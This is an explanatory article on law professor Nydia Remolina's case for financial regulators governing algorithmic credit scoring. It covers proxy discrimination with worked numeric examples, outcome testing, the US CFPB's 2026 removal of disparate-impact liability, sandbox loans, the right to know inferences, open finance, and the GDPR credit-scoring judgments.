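# Nydia Remolina on accountability for credit scoring and other automated financial decisions

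## Remolina's case for a larger role for financial regulators

Nydia Remolina, an assistant professor of law at Singapore Management University (SMU), studies financial regulation, including algorithmic credit scoring. Such scoring uses complex statistical or machine-learning models to predict whether a person will repay a loan, often with information from outside the usual credit file. She argues that financial regulators will have to do much of the work of protecting borrowers from unfair automated decisions, because better models, cleaner data and voluntary ethical principles will not protect them.

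Remolina came to the subject from banking. After a law degree at Pontificia Universidad Javeriana in Colombia, she joined Grupo Bancolombia, a large Latin American financial group, in 2010 and managed its regulation and policy affairs from 2011 to 2015. She then took a master's degree at Stanford, practised at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell in New York, and in 2017 served as a senior adviser to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). According to her curriculum vitae, Singapore Management University's *Nydia Remolina* (2026), she advised Bancolombia again from 2017 to 2021, and from 2019 she also worked as a research associate at the university's Centre for AI and Data Governance. She has held her present post since January 2022. According to the faculty page, Singapore Management University's *Nydia Remolina Leon*, she has also been deputy director of the Centre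 for Commercial Law in Asia since July 2025. She and Aurelio Gurrea-Martinez edited *Artificial intelligence in finance* (2023), a volume on the risks and regulation of AI in the sector. Her work for Bancolombia is relevant because banks have their own reasons to like one of her proposals, comparable rules for banks and their newer competitors, though this does not show whether the proposal is sound.

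### From data to decision

A credit score is a number that ranks people by how likely they are to repay. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2018), traditional models rely mainly on patterns in many borrowers' past credit performance and account transactions. Much of this data comes from credit bureaus, which collect repayment records from lenders. For each past loan, the modeller records what was known about the borrower at the time and whether the borrower later defaulted, usually within a fixed period such as twelve months.

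The modeller then fits a model to those records. A common choice is logistic regression, which gives each fact about the borrower a weight, adds up the weighted facts and converts the total into a probability of default $p$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

Here the $x$'s are facts such as income, missed payments or years of credit history, and the $b$'s are the weights that best fit the old loans. The score is often this probability converted to a scale that is easier to read and reversed so that a high number means low risk.

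A credit model estimates the probability that a borrower will default, but people at the lender decide whether to lend and at what interest rate. Suppose a hypothetical lender charges 20% interest on a one-year loan and expects to lose 60% of the principal if the borrower defaults. Ignoring funding and running costs, the loan breaks even where $(1-p)\times 0.20 = p\times 0.60$, with $p$ the probability of default, which gives $p = 0.25$. The lender might therefore refuse everyone with a predicted risk above 25%. Or it might adjust the interest rate to the risk. On the same assumptions, the break-even rate is about 6.7% for an applicant with a 10% risk and 15% for one with a 20% risk. A lender with an accurate model can still overcharge, for instance by setting the rate according to what a desperate borrower will accept.

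The lender also has a gap in its data, because it sees whether the people it accepted repay but usually learns nothing about the people it refused. A group that lenders have long turned away therefore stays poorly documented. Many of its members have a thin file, a credit record with too little history to support a reliable score.

Machine learning changes the modelling step. Gradient boosting, for example, builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) compares gradient boosting and neural networks with logistic regression on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of loans defaulted within twelve months. Gradient boosting and neural networks can pick up combinations of factors, so a recent change of job might count heavily against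 one applicant and hardly at all against another. But nobody can read the reason for a refusal from a list of weights. The World Bank says the outputs of such "black box" models are difficult or impossible to explain to the consumer.

The data has also changed, and *Financial regulation in the age of AI* (SMU City Perspectives, 2022), which reports Remolina's views, presents this as the bigger of the two changes. Credit bureaus have used statistical models for decades, but smartphones, social media and location tracking gave lenders new data to put into them. Information from outside the credit file is usually called alternative data. Kesari (2025) points out that paying rent or utility bills on time has an intuitive connection to repaying a loan, while an IP address, the number that identifies a device's internet connection, has little obvious connection. A machine-learning model can use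 either if it correlates with default.

Someone who has never had a loan may have years of phone bills that a lender could use to assess them. *Economic and Normative Implications of Algorithmic Credit Scoring* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) argues that algorithmic scoring can significantly improve banks' assessment of risk, especially for consumers whom older methods served badly. In *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting*, Lam (2024) sees the same promise but also explains that lenders have kept some of this data out of their models because it can act as a proxy, a permitted variable that carries information about a protected trait such as race or sex. In 2022, SMU City Perspectives considered the question of accuracy still open.

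Several firms may contribute to one credit decision. A bureau supplies the file, a specialist firm may supply a score or a whole model, and the lender applies it. Lenders now include large technology platforms as well as banks, and these platforms offer credit to the small businesses that trade on them. In Vietnam, Lainez (2021) found domestic and foreign start-ups, some of them Singaporean, selling machine-learning scores to lenders in what amounted to a legal vacuum. In the conference slides *AI Governance and Risk Management*, Remolina (2025) distinguishes the developers of an AI system from the financial institutions that deploy it, the businesses and consumers that use it, and the authorities that oversee it. Both developers and deployers have compliance duties in this scheme, and Remolina closes by asking whether vendors and institutions should share responsibility for managing technology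 risk.

### Four questions about accountability

Holding someone accountable for a decision means requiring them to justify it and acting if the justification fails. Accountability for credit decisions can be split into four questions: who must justify the decision, to whom, by what standard, and with what consequence. This division is an editorial way to organize Remolina's arguments and does not come from her work.

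A market trader applies for a small loan through a phone app and is refused within seconds. The app's operator, the bank behind it or the start-up that built the model could owe a justification, either to her or to a supervisor who will never learn of her case. That firm might have to show that the model never used her sex as an input, that it predicts default well, or that its refusals do not fall more heavily on one group without good reason. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. The outcome could be a second look at her application, a corrected record, a repaired model, a fine, or nothing.

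Good answers to some of the questions do not make up for a missing answer to another. A lender could send every rejected applicant a clear letter and still be free to reject them for a bad reason. Even if a regulator audited every model in the country, the trader might still have no way to correct the wrong phone number that caused her low score.

### The argument of the 2022 paper

Remolina (2022) makes this case mainly in *The Role of Financial Regulators in the Governance of Algorithmic Credit Scoring*, a 25-page research paper from the Centre for AI and Data Governance at Singapore Management University, first issued on 15 March 2022. In January 2026, her curriculum vitae still listed it as a working paper "submitted for publication". She had presented the argument at seminars since 2021, most recently at Monash University in 2024. This account is based on the paper's abstract, which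 appears in full in Public Citizen's *Remolina paper on the role of financial regulators in the governance*, and on summaries from her university and from The Regulatory Review, in *A New Approach to Regulating Credit-Scoring AI*.

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Algorithmic credit scoring creates five problems for borrowers, or fails to cure them.
2. Current approaches do not solve those problems in any of the eight jurisdictions she compares: Australia, Brazil, the European Union, Hong Kong, Kenya, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.
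3. Technical repairs, such as improved models and data free of bias, do not solve them either, and nor do AI laws, fair-lending regulation or guidelines on governing AI.
4. Financial regulators could solve them, or come much closer, with a particular set of tools.
5. So financial regulators should take a larger part in governing algorithmic credit scoring.

The first premise covers five problems, starting with discrimination. In a study of about 17,000 loan applicants, Remolina found that it persisted after sensitive inputs were removed. Second, consumers have little control over a model's results, because data-protection and consumer law often don't cover the scores and inferences that lenders draw. Third, excluded groups suffer from missing data, and SMU City Perspectives notes that a single blemish does far more damage to a thin credit file than to a thick one. Fourth, some lenders gain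 an advantage through regulatory arbitrage, by offering a similar service under lighter rules than banks face. Fifth, there is little oversight of alternative data, which lenders can use to find vulnerable borrowers as easily as to find reliable ones.

Five proposals address these problems. Lenders would have to undergo outcome testing, a periodic check of their models' decisions for unjustified differences between groups. Consumers would gain a right to know the scores and inferences behind a decision, so they could verify and challenge it. Banks and other lenders that use algorithmic scoring would follow comparable rules. In supervisory sandboxes, controlled trials overseen by a regulator, lenders would approve some loans to people with low scores to create the missing data. Open finance, the sharing of a customer's financial data between firms under set rules, would widen the range of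 information available for scoring. The first four proposals correspond fairly closely to the first four problems. Open finance corresponds less closely to the fifth, the oversight of alternative data, because it would bring one flow of data under a financial authority's control but lenders could still collect social media posts outside it.

The proposals also cover the four questions of accountability unevenly. Comparable rules address who must answer, since they would apply to every lender, whatever its licence. Outcome testing makes the lender answer to a supervisor and supplies a standard, while the right to know makes it answer to the borrower. Sandboxes and open finance give more people a chance of a fair assessment, which matters a great deal for access to credit, but they do not in themselves oblige anyone to justify a refusal. The proposals are least developed on consequences. SMU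 City Perspectives reports that Remolina wants lenders to correct models that discriminate, but it is much less clear what should happen to a lender that finds a disparity and keeps the model anyway.

The argument depends mostly on the third and fourth premises. The third is too strong if read literally, because it lists fair-lending regulation among the things that do not work. Mandatory testing under a supervisor is itself a kind of fair-lending regulation, and the abstract recommends it as a way to promote fair lending. It is more sensible to read the premise as the claim that none of these remedies works when nobody checks the results. Remolina then has no need to deny technical progress. Lam, for instance, offers a method for removing bias from alternative data and reports better accuracy across racial groups on a public credit dataset. Even if the method does everything Lam hopes, somebody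 still has to get lenders to adopt it, including those that make money from the bias, and find out whether it works for their own customers.

Evidence from the United States, where fair-lending supervision is well established, gives this milder version some support. For Upturn's *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), researchers interviewed 35 people involved in fair lending. They found that financial institutions maintain a minimum of anti-discrimination practice that is largely absent in other fields, and that supervisory examinations have been the main driver of compliance work. These findings support the fourth premise and weigh against a flat claim that fair-lending regulation fails. The interviews also showed that firms test for discrimination in widely different ways, and that the practical results often depended on business incentives and how firms handled regulatory uncertainty. Such interviews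 can establish why a bank runs its tests, but they are much weaker evidence on whether fewer borrowers face discrimination as a result.

The best reason to give this role to financial regulators, rather than courts or data-protection authorities, comes from a point that The Regulatory Review attributes to Remolina. When an algorithm decides, victims of discrimination may never learn that they have a claim. Trade-secret law hides the method, and even the model's owner may be unable to interpret it fully. Our market trader sees only her own refusal. If the model refuses women like her twice as often as comparable men, the pattern appears only in the lender's records of thousands of decisions, and a supervisor with the power to demand those records is far better placed to find it than she is. But supervisors may not use that power. The World Bank remarks that regulators should in principle police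 the design and use of lending algorithms but mostly do not, so giving them new tools might change little.

The conclusion's ambition is also open to question. According to the abstract in Public Citizen, the proposals are meant to solve the problems in any jurisdiction. A few months later, in the SMU City Perspectives account, Remolina stressed that each jurisdiction faces its own challenges and that regulators need more empirical studies before choosing specific steps. The two positions are compatible if the five proposals are general options for each country to adapt. But adapting them would then be the hard part, and a regulator with only a few staff may be unable to run a sandbox that suits Singapore.

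Remolina sees some value in voluntary schemes. One is Veritas, a project in which Singapore's financial regulator and the industry turn broad fairness principles into worked tests. In 2022 she called it a very good step but accepted that it left problems unsolved. In *AI governance and algorithmic auditing in financial institutions*, published in 2025, she credited Veritas and similar Singaporean tools with giving auditors measurable standards for particular uses such as credit scoring. She still counted their voluntary nature among their main limitations, and said audits should also cover the people who read a model's output and act on it.

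## Discrimination and the testing of outcomes

A lender can put a group of borrowers at a disadvantage without asking who belongs to it. That is the main reason Remolina wants supervisors to examine a model's decisions as well as its input data.

The simplest form of discrimination uses a protected trait directly. Some US lenders once required single women to find a male co-signer for a mortgage, according to congressional testimony cited by Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022) in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*. Lenders have also used proxies, such as address for race. Under redlining, they refused to lend in certain neighbourhoods because people of colour lived there. A lender can also adopt a neutral rule that unintentionally disadvantages one group more than others. American lawyers call the direct use of a protected trait or the deliberate use of a proxy "disparate treatment",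 and the unequal results of a neutral rule "disparate impact".

Machine learning makes it hard to tell a proxy from a neutral rule. The software derives the weight given to an applicant's address from correlations in data on past loans, so nobody decides how much the address should count.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. The lender's model receives the price of each applicant's phone but no information about their group. It approves 90% of applicants with expensive phones and 40% of those with cheap ones, regardless of group. In group A, 20% of applicants own cheap phones, compared with 70% in group B.

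| | Costly phone | Cheap phone | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 720 of 800 approved | 80 of 200 approved | 800 (80%) |
| Group B | 270 of 300 approved | 280 of 700 approved | 550 (55%) |

People with the same phone have the same chance of a loan, but the groups' approval rates still differ by 25 percentage points. Banning the use of group membership would not change this, because the lender never had that information. Removing the phone price might not help much either if the model also receives shopping habits or locations that vary in the same way.

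### What Remolina's study found

The roughly 17,000 observations in Remolina's study contained both traditional and alternative data on loan applicants. According to SMU City Perspectives, discrimination persisted when the sensitive trait was left out of the inputs, because other variables reflected that trait. SMU City Perspectives does not identify the lender, the country, the trait or the type of model, and gives no figure for the gap between groups, either with the trait included or without it.

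One dataset is enough to refute the claim that removing a sensitive input always eliminates discrimination, but how often removal fails in other markets remains unknown. Without an effect size, nobody can tell whether the remaining discrimination was slight or severe. Calling it unfair also requires knowing how the applicants compared as borrowers, not only that their approvals differed.

A much larger official study points partly the other way. In 2007, at Congress's direction, the US Federal Reserve combined Social Security records of sensitive traits with a national sample of credit records. According to Kumar and colleagues, the Federal Reserve found that credit scores had a "differential effect" across groups but concluded that credit characteristics did not act as proxies for race and ethnicity. They see limitations in the definition of a proxy that the Federal Reserve used to reach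 that conclusion. The study also examined conventional credit records, so its result has little bearing on data from phones and social media, which worry Remolina most.

### Omitted variables and proxies

SMU City Perspectives calls the effect in Remolina's study "omitted variable bias". This is a term from statistics, and it covers less than proxy discrimination does. Suppose an outcome $y$, such as default, depends on an observed fact $x$ and on a group trait $s$:

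$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \beta_2 s + \varepsilon$$

If the modeller leaves out $s$, the fitted weight on $x$ tends towards $\beta_1 + \beta_2\delta$ instead of $\beta_1$, where $\delta$ measures how $s$ varies with $x$. The weight on $x$ then includes part of the missing trait's effect. This distortion does not occur if the trait has no effect of its own ($\beta_2 = 0$) or is unrelated to $x$ ($\delta = 0$).

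In the phone example, suppose that 5% of A and 15% of B would default, and that the price of the phone makes no difference within either group. Cheap-phone owners would then default 12.8% of the time and expensive-phone owners 7.7%, purely because B owns most of the cheap phones. A model fitted without group data would give all cheap-phone owners lower scores, including those in A, whose risk is only 5%. This is omitted variable bias, and the phone is a pure proxy because its price helps predict default only by indicating group membership.

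Suppose instead that, in both groups, 20% of cheap-phone owners default and 5% of expensive-phone owners do. Once the lender knows which phone an applicant owns, group membership doesn't help predict default, so the weight on the phone is correct and there is no omitted variable bias. B still gets fewer loans. If the lender chose to use phone prices in order to keep B out, it discriminated by proxy, however well they predict default. Omitted variable bias is therefore one way a banned input can influence decisions again, and a lender could remove it without closing the gap in loans between the groups.

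### When a gap is unjustified

In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, Hurlin, Perignon and Saurin (2021) propose testing whether a model treats protected and unprotected groups differently and, if so, whether creditworthiness alone explains the difference. If it does not, they say, the model violates the fair-lending principle and may be illegal.

For the phone lender, this means measuring repayment rates separately for each group and type of phone. The lender has some justification for its rule if owners of cheap phones default more often within both groups, but none if they repay as well as owners of expensive phones. Even if the rule has some justification, another variable, such as rent payments, might predict default equally well and leave a smaller gap between the groups. American disparate-impact cases follow a similar order. The plaintiff shows that a policy harms a protected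 group, the lender may answer that the policy serves a legitimate business need, and the plaintiff may reply that the lender refused a less discriminatory alternative.

But the lender has repayment records only for the 1,350 people it approved. It refused 200 people in A and 450 in B, and 420 of those 450 owned cheap phones, so it has the least evidence on the point in dispute. Lenders sometimes use "reject inference", which *Best Practices for Responsible Machine Learning in Credit Scoring* (2024) describes as a way to bring data from rejected applications into a model. The lender still has to assume something about how rejected applicants would have behaved, and it cannot fully check that assumption against the loans it made.

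### How mandatory testing would work

To vet inputs, US regulators have asked for a "nexus" between alternative data and creditworthiness, which they have variously described as sufficient, logical, close or significant. In *Stories, Statistics, and the Regulation of Alternative Data*, Kesari and Verstraete (2025) argue that such tests reward plausible stories, which are easy to make up. If a model found that people who drink coffee at breakfast repay more reliably, someone could explain that coffee drinkers are more alert and remember their bills. Kesari and Verstraete want regulators to measure predictive accuracy. This supports Remolina's distrust of input rules, though a variable could pass a test of accuracy and still produce an avoidable gap between groups.

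The abstract in Public Citizen calls Remolina's periodic tests a "testing supervisory process", so she evidently expects supervisors to be involved, but it is unclear how much of the testing they would do themselves.

An American case suggests that supervisors should do some of the testing themselves. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main US regulator for consumer finance, sent the online lender Upstart a letter assuring it that its model would not trigger enforcement action. In return, Upstart was to report on the applications it received, how it decided which to approve, and how the model affected access to credit for underserved people. According to Kumar and colleagues, advocacy groups objected that the CFPB had not tried to replicate the company's own fair-lending analysis. A lender that designs and runs its own test can choose the groups, the period and the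 measure, but it has much less room to do so if a supervisor reruns even part of the test on the raw records.

The simplest measure compares approval rates. In employment cases, US practice often refers to an "80% rule", under which a group's success rate should be at least four-fifths of the comparison group's. The phone lender would fail, since one group's 55% approval rate is about 69% of the other group's 80%. But higher courts generally expect plaintiffs to compare qualified applicants, and federal agencies have preferred statistics that hold the drivers of creditworthiness constant. Such controls are sensible, but they make it easy for a lender to explain away a disparity. If the analyst holds phone price constant, the gap in the example disappears, because the lender treats people with the same phone alike. So a supervisor has to ask whether each control variable belongs in the analysis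 before trusting the result.

A failed test should lead to a repair. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022), the later version of Hurlin and colleagues' paper, shows how to find the variables responsible for a lack of fairness and use them to improve the trade-off between fairness and performance. The phone lender could refit its model without phone prices, or with less weight on them, and measure how much accuracy it loses. If the loss is trivial, the lender has little excuse for keeping the old model.

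Lenders already recheck models for accuracy. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a scoring system may use age as a predictor only if the lender revalidates the system often enough to show that it still predicts risk soundly. An outcome test could use many of the same loan records, but it would also need data on the borrowers' protected traits, and adding that data causes a good deal of trouble.

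### Objections to outcome testing

Lenders outside the mortgage market generally may not ask US applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. A separate law requires many mortgage lenders to collect applicants' race and gender. Regulation B makes an exception to the ban for a self-test, in which the lender asks for the information only to check its own compliance and tells applicants that answering is voluntary. Few lenders use this exception, and one explanation Kumar and colleagues cite is that lenders fear the data will support claims of bias against them. Without this data, the CFPB has in some enforcement actions estimated race from surnames and addresses, which is inexpensive but misclassifies some people.

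Remolina's proposal would therefore need a rule on data as well as a duty to test. One workable rule, suggested by the self-test exception, would give the sensitive data to the people checking the model but not to the people making loans. That would not satisfy everyone. In 2003 the Federal Reserve rejected a proposal to lift the ban on collecting this data and to require some of it, partly because creditors might use it to discriminate. Many members of Congress, consumer advocates and researchers found that reason unconvincing.

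Reasonable measures of fairness can also conflict, which is a harder problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a score sorts people into a high band, where 90% would repay, and a low band, where 50% would. These rates hold in both group A and group B, which have 1,000 members each, but the high band contains 750 people from A and only 250 from B. The lender approves only the high band. Its approved borrowers default at the same rate in both groups, 10%, which looks fair. Yet it approves 84% of the people in A who would have repaid (675 of 800) and only 38% of those in B (225 of 600).

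The lender could approve more of B's reliable borrowers by lending to part of B's low band, but then its borrowers in B would default more often than those in A. Statistics cannot settle which inequality is worse, so a regulator has to choose, and the published accounts of Remolina's proposal do not report a choice. This makes testing more contentious, but it is still useful. A supervisor who sees both figures learns that the lender is missing most of the reliable borrowers in B and can ask whether better data would find them.

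The remaining objection is that groups may really differ in risk. Sometimes they will, and a test like that of Hurlin and colleagues should then clear the lender. But it is harder to tell which differences are real. The World Bank notes that women had less formal financial history and suffered from discrimination, and that data on people's credit limits reflects both. A short history is mostly an absence of evidence, and a lender that treats it as evidence of high risk is making a mistake that a good test could expose.

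What the model replaces also matters. Lenders argue that scoring tends to expand credit to minority applicants compared with other methods, and Kumar and colleagues find this credible. A model with a 25-point gap might be an improvement on loan officers with a 40-point gap. A regulator that forced the lender to withdraw the model without considering what would replace it could leave B worse off.

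### Unequal effects under US law

US federal policy has recently moved away from outcome testing. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that now include race, sex and age. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Act, stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful because of its results. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule that removed the test and stated that the Act does not provide for it. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, gives the effective date as 21 July 2026.

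The CFPB argues that the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court accepted such claims about housing in 2015 because the Fair Housing Act refers to the consequences of actions, and the CFPB finds no similar language in the credit statute. Opponents pointed to a 1976 Senate report, which said courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices. Two federal appeals courts had found that the credit statute allows disparate-impact claims and two more had assumed so, but the CFPB replied that none of them had analysed the text closely. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal came from individuals, and a majority of all comments opposed it.

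Neutral criteria now break the federal credit rule only if they work as proxies that someone designed or applied intending to favour or harm a protected group. Rejected applicants in B would have to show that intention behind the use of phone prices, but if software found the correlation by itself, there may have been no such intention. Critics raised this point about AI models. The CFPB answered that deliberate proxies remain illegal, and that liability for effects could burden AI developers and hold back models that expand access to credit. Some lenders asked it to confirm that they may still estimate applicants' demographics to check their own compliance, but it declined to put such guidance in the regulation.

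The CFPB has a serious argument. A lender that fears liability for unequal results may choose policies by their racial effects, which the CFPB considers contrary to the Act's purpose and possibly unconstitutional. The same objection applies to Remolina's remedy. A lender that stops using phone prices and uses rent payments instead still applies one rule to every applicant, but it chose that rule partly for its effect on B. The central question in the American dispute is whether this is ordinary care or race-conscious decision-making, and better statistics will not resolve it.

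The rule has not settled the law. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn parts of it, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such suit. Mortgage applicants can still rely on the Fair Housing Act, and some states are moving to strengthen protections. California's legislature passed a bill to step up enforcement, according to Place (2026) in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*. New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders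 towards race-conscious choices, according to Romero (2026) in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

Remolina already counted the United States among the countries with inadequate protection in 2022, when the effects test was still in force. The test's removal strengthens her complaint about rules that cover only inputs. It also makes her remedy harder to adopt there, because a federal supervisor that found an unintended gap, such as one in credit-card approvals, could not act on it as a breach of Regulation B.

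### Thin files and sandbox loans

Testing can reveal that a model serves a group badly because the lender knows too little about it. A thin file makes a score noisy for much the same reason that a small opinion poll is unreliable. Imagine someone who misses 5% of payments in the long run. If each payment is treated as an independent draw, the observed share of missed payments has a standard error of

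$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of payments on file. With 100 payments that is about 2 percentage points, and with five it is nearly 10. One missed payment out of five looks like a 20% failure rate.

Remolina's proposed sandbox loans would show how well people with low scores repay. Lenders could compare the results with the model's predictions and refit the model. They would need to pick borrowers at random from the low-scoring group, because if staff chose the most promising applicants, the data would cover only those applicants.

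The CFPB's 2026 rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to select people for special credit programmes. A sandbox that selects people by low credit score or short credit history would avoid that problem, and the CFPB still mentions credit inexperience in its commentary as a reason to design a new product.

Somebody has to pay for the experiment. Suppose the hypothetical lender from earlier, which earns 20% interest on a good loan and loses 60% of the principal on a bad one, makes 1,000 sandbox loans of $500 to people with a predicted default risk of 35%. If the prediction is right, it loses about $40,000 and 350 borrowers default. If the true risk is 20%, it gains about $20,000 and learns that it was wrongly refusing a profitable group of borrowers, though 200 people still default. Competitors would also benefit from that discovery if the regulator shared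 the data, so a lender that bears the losses alone has good reason to stay out or keep the results secret. A public guarantee would make lenders more willing to take part, but it would put taxpayers' money at risk. Neither SMU City Perspectives nor The Regulatory Review reports who Remolina thinks should pay.

They also report no protection for the borrowers who default, who have the most to lose. These borrowers would have a debt they could not repay and a default on a credit file with little else in it, so an experiment meant to include them could shut them out of credit for years. A regulator could keep the loans small, limit collection and keep sandbox defaults out of credit-bureau records. But borrowers who know that a default will have few lasting consequences may repay less carefully, and the results would then apply to a loan with milder terms than the one the lender plans to sell.

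## Explanation, challenge and redress

Outcome tests can show that a lender treats a group badly, but they do little for a person who has been refused a loan. That person might want the raw data the lender holds, the inference drawn from it (such as a credit score), the reasons for the decision, a review that can change it, or compensation. A law that grants one of these may leave out the others.

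### One refused applicant

Ana, an invented freelance bookkeeper, earns $24,000 a year from one long-standing client, who pays her $6,000 every three months. She applies for a one-year loan of $3,000. The lender measures how much her income varies by dividing the standard deviation of her monthly deposits, $s$, by their average, $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{variation} = \frac{s}{\bar{x}} \approx \frac{2{,}830}{2{,}000} \approx 1.4$$

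The lender's software measures how much Ana's deposits vary by month and labels any result above 0.5 "unstable income". If it counted by quarter instead, the result for the same deposits would be zero. The label raises the model's estimate of Ana's default risk from 20% to 28%, and the lender refuses everyone above 25%.

Ana asks for her data and receives a list of deposits. Every figure is right, so she has nothing to correct. The mistake is in the label, which she can dispute only if she sees it. Even then she doesn't know whether the label caused the refusal, so she also needs the reasons. Reasons alone don't oblige anyone to act, so she also needs a review by somebody with the power to recalculate and approve the loan. Suppose that by the time she gets the review, she has borrowed elsewhere at 45% interest instead of 20%. The mistake has cost her about $750 over the year, and she can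 recover that only through compensation.

### What the right to know would add

Remolina's right to know is meant to cover the label, which data-protection law often leaves out. The abstract in Public Citizen defines the right as covering the outcomes of the algorithm, "including opinion data and inferences". Transparency guidelines do not fill this gap in the law because, as SMU City Perspectives reports, they mostly encourage disclosure without requiring it.

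Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) ruled on the use of "opinion data" in credit decisions in *HSBC Bank (Singapore) Limited* (2021). HSBC had turned down a man's application for a credit card in 2018. He asked for the bank's internal evaluation report and got a copy with five fields blacked out. The deputy commissioner agreed that the fields were his personal data, including the four that an algorithm had generated. But Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act exempts opinion data kept solely for an evaluative purpose, which includes deciding whether to award a contract, so the applicant had no right to see the fields or have them corrected. Under this ruling Ana could see her deposits but not her label, and Remolina's proposal would reverse that.

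The proposal is less clear about the reasons lenders must give. According to The Regulatory Review, Remolina objects that consumers can often get a credit report but can't see how it was produced, so they cannot learn how to improve their scores. Yet a lender could disclose "unstable income" and "28%" without explaining how much the unstable income contributed to that figure. She also wants all lenders to tell borrowers what they report to credit bureaus, which would at least help Ana find out whether bad information about her had spread.

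The abstract and the two summaries don't explain who would hear a challenge based on the disclosed inference, how quickly, or whether the lender would have to change a wrong decision. They don't mention compensation either. Of the five things Ana might want, the proposal firmly secures the inference, while access to raw data already exists in many places.

### Digital self-determination

Remolina bases the right to know on digital self-determination, the idea that people should be able to decide how firms use data about them and how those firms represent them. *The Paths to Digital Self-Determination* (Remolina and Findlay, 2021) develops a framework for this idea from older theories of self-determination. It describes how attitudes to data range widely, from treating it as property that people can sell to sharing it for a community's benefit. In *12 FAQs on Digital Self-Determination* (2022),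 Mark Findlay, who directed the university centre where Remolina worked, stresses that the idea goes beyond individual autonomy, because data is essentially messages between people.

Credit scoring supports Findlay's point. Ana's label counts against her because other people with uneven deposits failed to repay, and she can't control their data, however well she controls her own. Self-determination also can't mean that applicants choose their own scores, since a lender needs a reliable estimate. A more workable version would let Ana see how the lender has described her and respond with evidence.

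### Does open finance help her?

Open finance could supply some of that evidence. Ana could authorise her bank to send the lender several years of deposit records, which would show the client paying on the same dates every year. Remolina favours such sharing partly because banking data is already under financial supervision.

Sharing her data also exposes Ana. The Philadelphia Fed's *Who Benefits When Banks Must Share Your Data* notes that open banking, the version limited to bank data, generally involves far more detailed information than credit bureaus hold, including spending patterns and clues to personal behaviour. It also cites a finding by Tania Babina and co-authors, from research on 49 countries, that open banking policies increase investment in financial technology firms. That is good evidence that new competitors will appear, but it does not establish that they will treat Ana better.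 The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Open Finance* (2026) lists greater data-governance concerns among the risks of combining AI with open finance.

Consent may protect borrowers less than it seems to. Suppose four groups of equal size have default risks of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. A lender that cannot tell them apart prices every loan for the average risk, 12.5%. People in the two safer groups gain by sharing their data. The other two groups average 17.5%, so the 15% group shares too, and the lender can assume that anyone who refuses has a 20% risk. A safe borrower who refuses because she values privacy would be charged as much as a risky one. A regulator could forbid lenders to penalise a refusal to share, but would have trouble enforcing this, because the people who refuse may really be riskier on average.

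In *Open finance* (2023), Remolina compares the market-based approach of Hong Kong, Singapore and the United States with compulsory schemes in the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia. She also examines Singapore's promotion of cross-border data sharing. She finds that no approach is best everywhere, though she thinks the evidence seems to favour the market-based one for developing open finance. However, fast growth is a poor guide to consumer protection. Whether sharing data strengthens Ana's position depends more on whether she can limit it to one purpose, such as proving that her income is regular, and whether she can still get a fair offer if she declines to share.

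### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to what Remolina asked for in 2022, largely because of two later judgments by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. It allows such decisions where a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When a firm relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

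The first judgment, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ, SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its methods. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and argued that its customers made the decisions. The German court saw that this could leave OQ unable to get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not owe her one if it had not made the decision, and the lender did not know how the score was calculated.

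The CJEU closed this gap by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. The case then went back to the German court to decide whether national law permitted the scoring. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that the ruling did not settle how much an agency must explain.

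In CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The firm told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. Her score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), which makes the refusal harder to understand. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the firm would have to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

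The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) says that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm does not meet this requirement. The firm might explain how far different data would have changed the result.

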